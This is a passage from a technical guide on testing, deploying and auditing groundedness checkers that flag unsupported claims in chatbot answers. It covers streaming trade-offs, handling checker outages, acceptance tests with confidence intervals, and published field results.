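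The Google, Microsoft and Amazon pages also give no miss rate or false-alarm rate for their checks. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on the wider product, which mainly detects harmful content, notes that no single accuracy estimate applies to everyone because accuracy depends on the customer's use and data. A provider can still publish benchmark results, as OpenAI does for its check, including the AUROC and the recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. Shelf, a company that sells knowledge-management software, tested Microsoft's check on a set that included deliberately altered answers. About 73% of the flags were right, but the check caught only 35% of the altered answers. This is a single vendor's test, and the service may have improved since, but a miss rate this high is reason enough to test such a service before buying it.

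### Text that readers see before the check

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying words as the generator produces them. The checker needs at least a complete claim before it can give a verdict, so a reader may see the claim before the verdict is ready.

Suppose a generator writes ten sentences at one per second and a check takes half a second. The operator has three main choices:

| Method | First words appear | Last verdict arrives | Can readers see a claim before its verdict? |
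|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | After 10.5 seconds | After 10.5 seconds | No |
| Release each sentence once it passes | After 1.5 seconds | After 10.5 seconds | No |
| Stream everything, then mark it | Almost at once | After 10.5 seconds | Yes, for up to about 10 seconds |

Releasing one sentence at a time looks best here, and it usually is for short factual answers, provided the checker keeps up. If each check took two seconds and the system ran them one after another, the last sentence would appear after 21 seconds instead of 10.5. Running several checks at once would fix this delay.

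The checker also has to receive complete sentences, along with earlier ones if they explain a pronoun. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters for checking streamed output from its agents. If a new piece began at the second sentence of the library summary, it would end after "and borrowers will", and the next would begin with "not be charged late fees", which no checker could judge properly on its own. An operator using such a service should raise the interval or split the text at sentence boundaries before sending it.

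Even if the system keeps a failed sentence from the reader, the sentence is still in the generator's input and can influence everything that follows. If the generator has just written that there will be no late fees, it may add that borrowers needn't hurry back. The system can stop the generator, remove the sentence and resume generation from there, though this adds a delay. Checks for missing information, such as the 30 June date, have to wait until the answer is complete.

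Some products check text while streaming it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode that shows text immediately and blocks later pieces once it finds a problem. (The default mode holds each piece until the check finishes.) NVIDIA's toolkit for building such checks does something similar by default, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify, and aborts the stream when a check fails. Stopping the stream makes sense for abusive text, which might otherwise continue, but it is a poor response to an unsupported claim. The claim stays on the screen, and the reader loses the rest of the answer, most of which may be sound.

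Marking the text afterwards avoids that, but the application must be able to change what it has already displayed. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends filtering before display for applications that can't remove text later. Portkey, which makes software that sits between applications and language models, sends the verdict after the whole answer and the end-of-stream signal, so an application that stops listening at that signal would miss the verdict.

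Holding the whole answer until it has been checked is safest when sentences depend on each other or an error could cause serious harm. However, the groundedness filter built into Microsoft's hosted models works only on streamed output. An operator who turned streaming off to hold the text back would lose that filter and have to call the separate service. The application should instead receive the stream and keep it hidden until the check is complete.

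### When the checker is unavailable

A checker can time out, return an error or reject an input that is too long. Amazon's check, for instance, accepts responses of up to 5,000 characters, and Google's accepts up to 4,096 tokens. The worst way to handle such a failure is to treat it as a pass. This mistake is easy to make in code because a failed check and a clean answer can both produce an empty list of flags. The system therefore needs to record every claim as passed, flagged or not checked.

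If the checker fails, the system can retry once and then try a backup checker, which needs its own threshold and must be tested separately. If the backup fails too, the system has to withhold the text or publish it as unchecked, and it can choose by comparing the costs used for flagged claims. Suppose one claim in ten is unsupported. With the council's earlier costs of £20 for an error and £5 for a lost correct claim, publishing an unchecked claim costs 0.1 × £20 = £2 on average and withholding it costs 0.9 × £5 = £4.50, so the council should publish it with a "not checked" label. If an error cost £200, as it might with advice on medicines, publishing would cost £20 on average and the system should withhold the claim. It could still show the relevant source passages, since those don't depend on the checker.

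The operator should also set up an alarm that goes off when the share of unchecked answers rises. A long outage that nobody notices removes the safeguard, and an attacker could cause one by flooding the checker with requests.

### An acceptance test on local data

An operator should decide what would count as a pass before seeing any results. The council might require that the checker miss no more than 20% of unsupported claims, wrongly flag no more than 5% of supported ones, and answer within a second 95% of the time. The test then runs as follows:

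1. Collect recent outputs from the real generator, with the evidence saved at the time.
2. Have annotators label the claims under the agreed strict or lenient rule, without seeing the checker's verdicts.
3. Choose the threshold on half of the labelled responses and measure the error rates on the other half.
4. Compare the worst plausible error rate with the limit, not just the measured one.
5. Add difficult cases, such as altered dates, missing documents, planted instructions and answers that exceed the length limit.
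6. Run the check on live traffic for a few weeks without acting on its flags. Amazon's report-only setting allows this.
7. Switch the checker off and confirm that the system labels or withholds text as planned.

A checker that misses 15 of 100 unsupported claims fails step 4, even though 15% is below the 20% limit. The 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 9% to 23%, so the council can't be confident that it meets the limit. With 12 misses, the interval is about 7% to 20%, and the checker just passes.

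If one in ten claims is unsupported, finding 100 unsupported claims means labelling about 1,000, which takes about 67 hours at four minutes each. A much smaller test can still reject a bad checker. If a checker misses 15 of the first 30 unsupported claims, the confidence interval for its miss rate is about 33% to 67%, and the council can stop testing it. It therefore makes sense to label in batches and drop clearly bad checkers early.

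OpenAI provides a tool that runs a check on the operator's labelled data and reports AUROC and the precision of flags at chosen levels of recall. Precision is more useful for planning, because the operator can use it to estimate how many false alarms reviewers would handle to catch, say, 90% of the errors. The tools in NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* test each type of check separately. An operator still has to test the whole chain, since a good checker can't make up for a search that returns the wrong notice.

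### Audits of flagged and unflagged text

After launch, the operator should keep sampling flagged and unflagged claims separately, as in the earlier test on the operator's own outputs.

Suppose an annotator reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate among unflagged claims is q, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

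(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The error rate could be as high as about 1%. A handy approximation for samples without errors is 3 ÷ n, which also gives 1% here. Finding a few errors raises the bound:

| Errors found in 300 unflagged claims | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

A 1% bound on the share of unflagged claims that are unsupported does not bound the miss rate, which is the share of all unsupported claims that the checker fails to flag. Suppose a system produces 10,000 claims, and the checker flags 100, all correctly. If 1% of the other 9,900 are unsupported, the checker has caught 100 errors and missed 99, so it missed about half the errors even though 99% of the unflagged claims are supported.

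The calculation also assumes that the annotator recognises every error. If the annotator catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.2%. Errors tend to cluster within an answer, so 300 claims from 300 answers are better evidence than 300 claims from 25 answers. An operator can draw the claims at random from a large pool of answers.

Checking 300 claims at four minutes each takes 20 hours. A small operator could check 100 a month and combine three months of results, as long as nothing important changed during that time. Checking another 100 flagged claims a month would track the precision of flags to within about nine percentage points. Reader complaints belong in a separate list because they aren't a random sample.

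Between audits, the operator can watch the share of claims that the checker flags. A sudden change means something has happened but doesn't identify the cause. The generator may have improved, or a batch of documents may have disappeared from the index. A steady share doesn't prove that the system is working well, because misses and false alarms can increase together and leave the share unchanged.

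### Changes that require a new test

| Change | Why old results may no longer apply | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | A new model makes different and perhaps subtler errors | Newly labelled outputs |
| Prompt | Answers may become longer, more hedged or harder to split | Newly labelled outputs |
| Document collection | New documents may be longer, contain tables or contradict old ones | New outputs, plus the search |
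| Checker version or settings | The same claim can receive a different score | The existing labelled set, then the threshold and calibration |

Changing the splitter, language or audience can also invalidate old results. Changing the checker requires the least new labelling because the operator can test the new version on the same labelled claims and evidence. A new generator produces new claims, which someone has to label.

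A hosted checker can also change without any action by the operator. Microsoft promised in 2024 that its groundedness model would continuously improve, and such improvements can shift the scores. To detect this, an operator can run the same 200 labelled claims through the checker every night. If the scores change noticeably more than usual between runs, the operator should repeat the acceptance test. The nightly run could also expose an accidental return to Amazon's Classic tier.

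### Results from live systems

No published field results from medicine, law, news or public services appear to give error rates before and after such a check. The available studies measure either errors in unchecked text or how well a check performs in an experiment.

In law, *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools hallucinated more than 17% of the time, despite using retrieval. In news, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three products on reporting tasks and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers: 2 of 15 from Google's NotebookLM, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. These samples are too small to rank the products with any confidence. The figures from both papers support the case for checking, but they don't show how many errors a check would remove.

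*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a separate check that uses logical rules instead of a language model to compare generated summaries with patient records. The check was tested in an experiment on a clinical dataset, so the results can't show what happens when busy staff receive the flags. Xie and Ni's news correction system was also tested in an experiment, where it left most of the inserted errors in place.

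The closest thing to a field result comes from DoorDash, a delivery company that checks the answers its chatbot gives to drivers. It first tried a more sophisticated checker but dropped it because of the cost and delay. The replacement compares the meaning of each answer with the company's help articles, and a language model examines only the answers flagged as suspicious. ZenML, which publishes summaries of how companies use language models, reports that the system reduced hallucinations by 90% and severe compliance problems by 99%.

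Those percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A 90% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of answers to 2%, or from 1% to 0.1%. The first step is also likely to miss some errors in small details. An answer that gives the wrong reopening month for a library is very similar in meaning to the correct notice, so it might pass without the language model ever examining it. In a later post, DoorDash also reports a 90% reduction in hallucinations in simulated conversations, which carried over to live use. That improvement came from testing changes to the chatbot before release, so it isn't evidence for checking answers afterwards.

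Because the check runs on finished text, an operator can measure its effect fairly easily by saving each answer before and after the check. Annotators then label both versions of a random sample of answers without knowing which is which, counting unsupported claims and correct claims lost. Both versions answer the same questions from the same evidence, so a change in the generator or in what people ask can't explain the difference between them.
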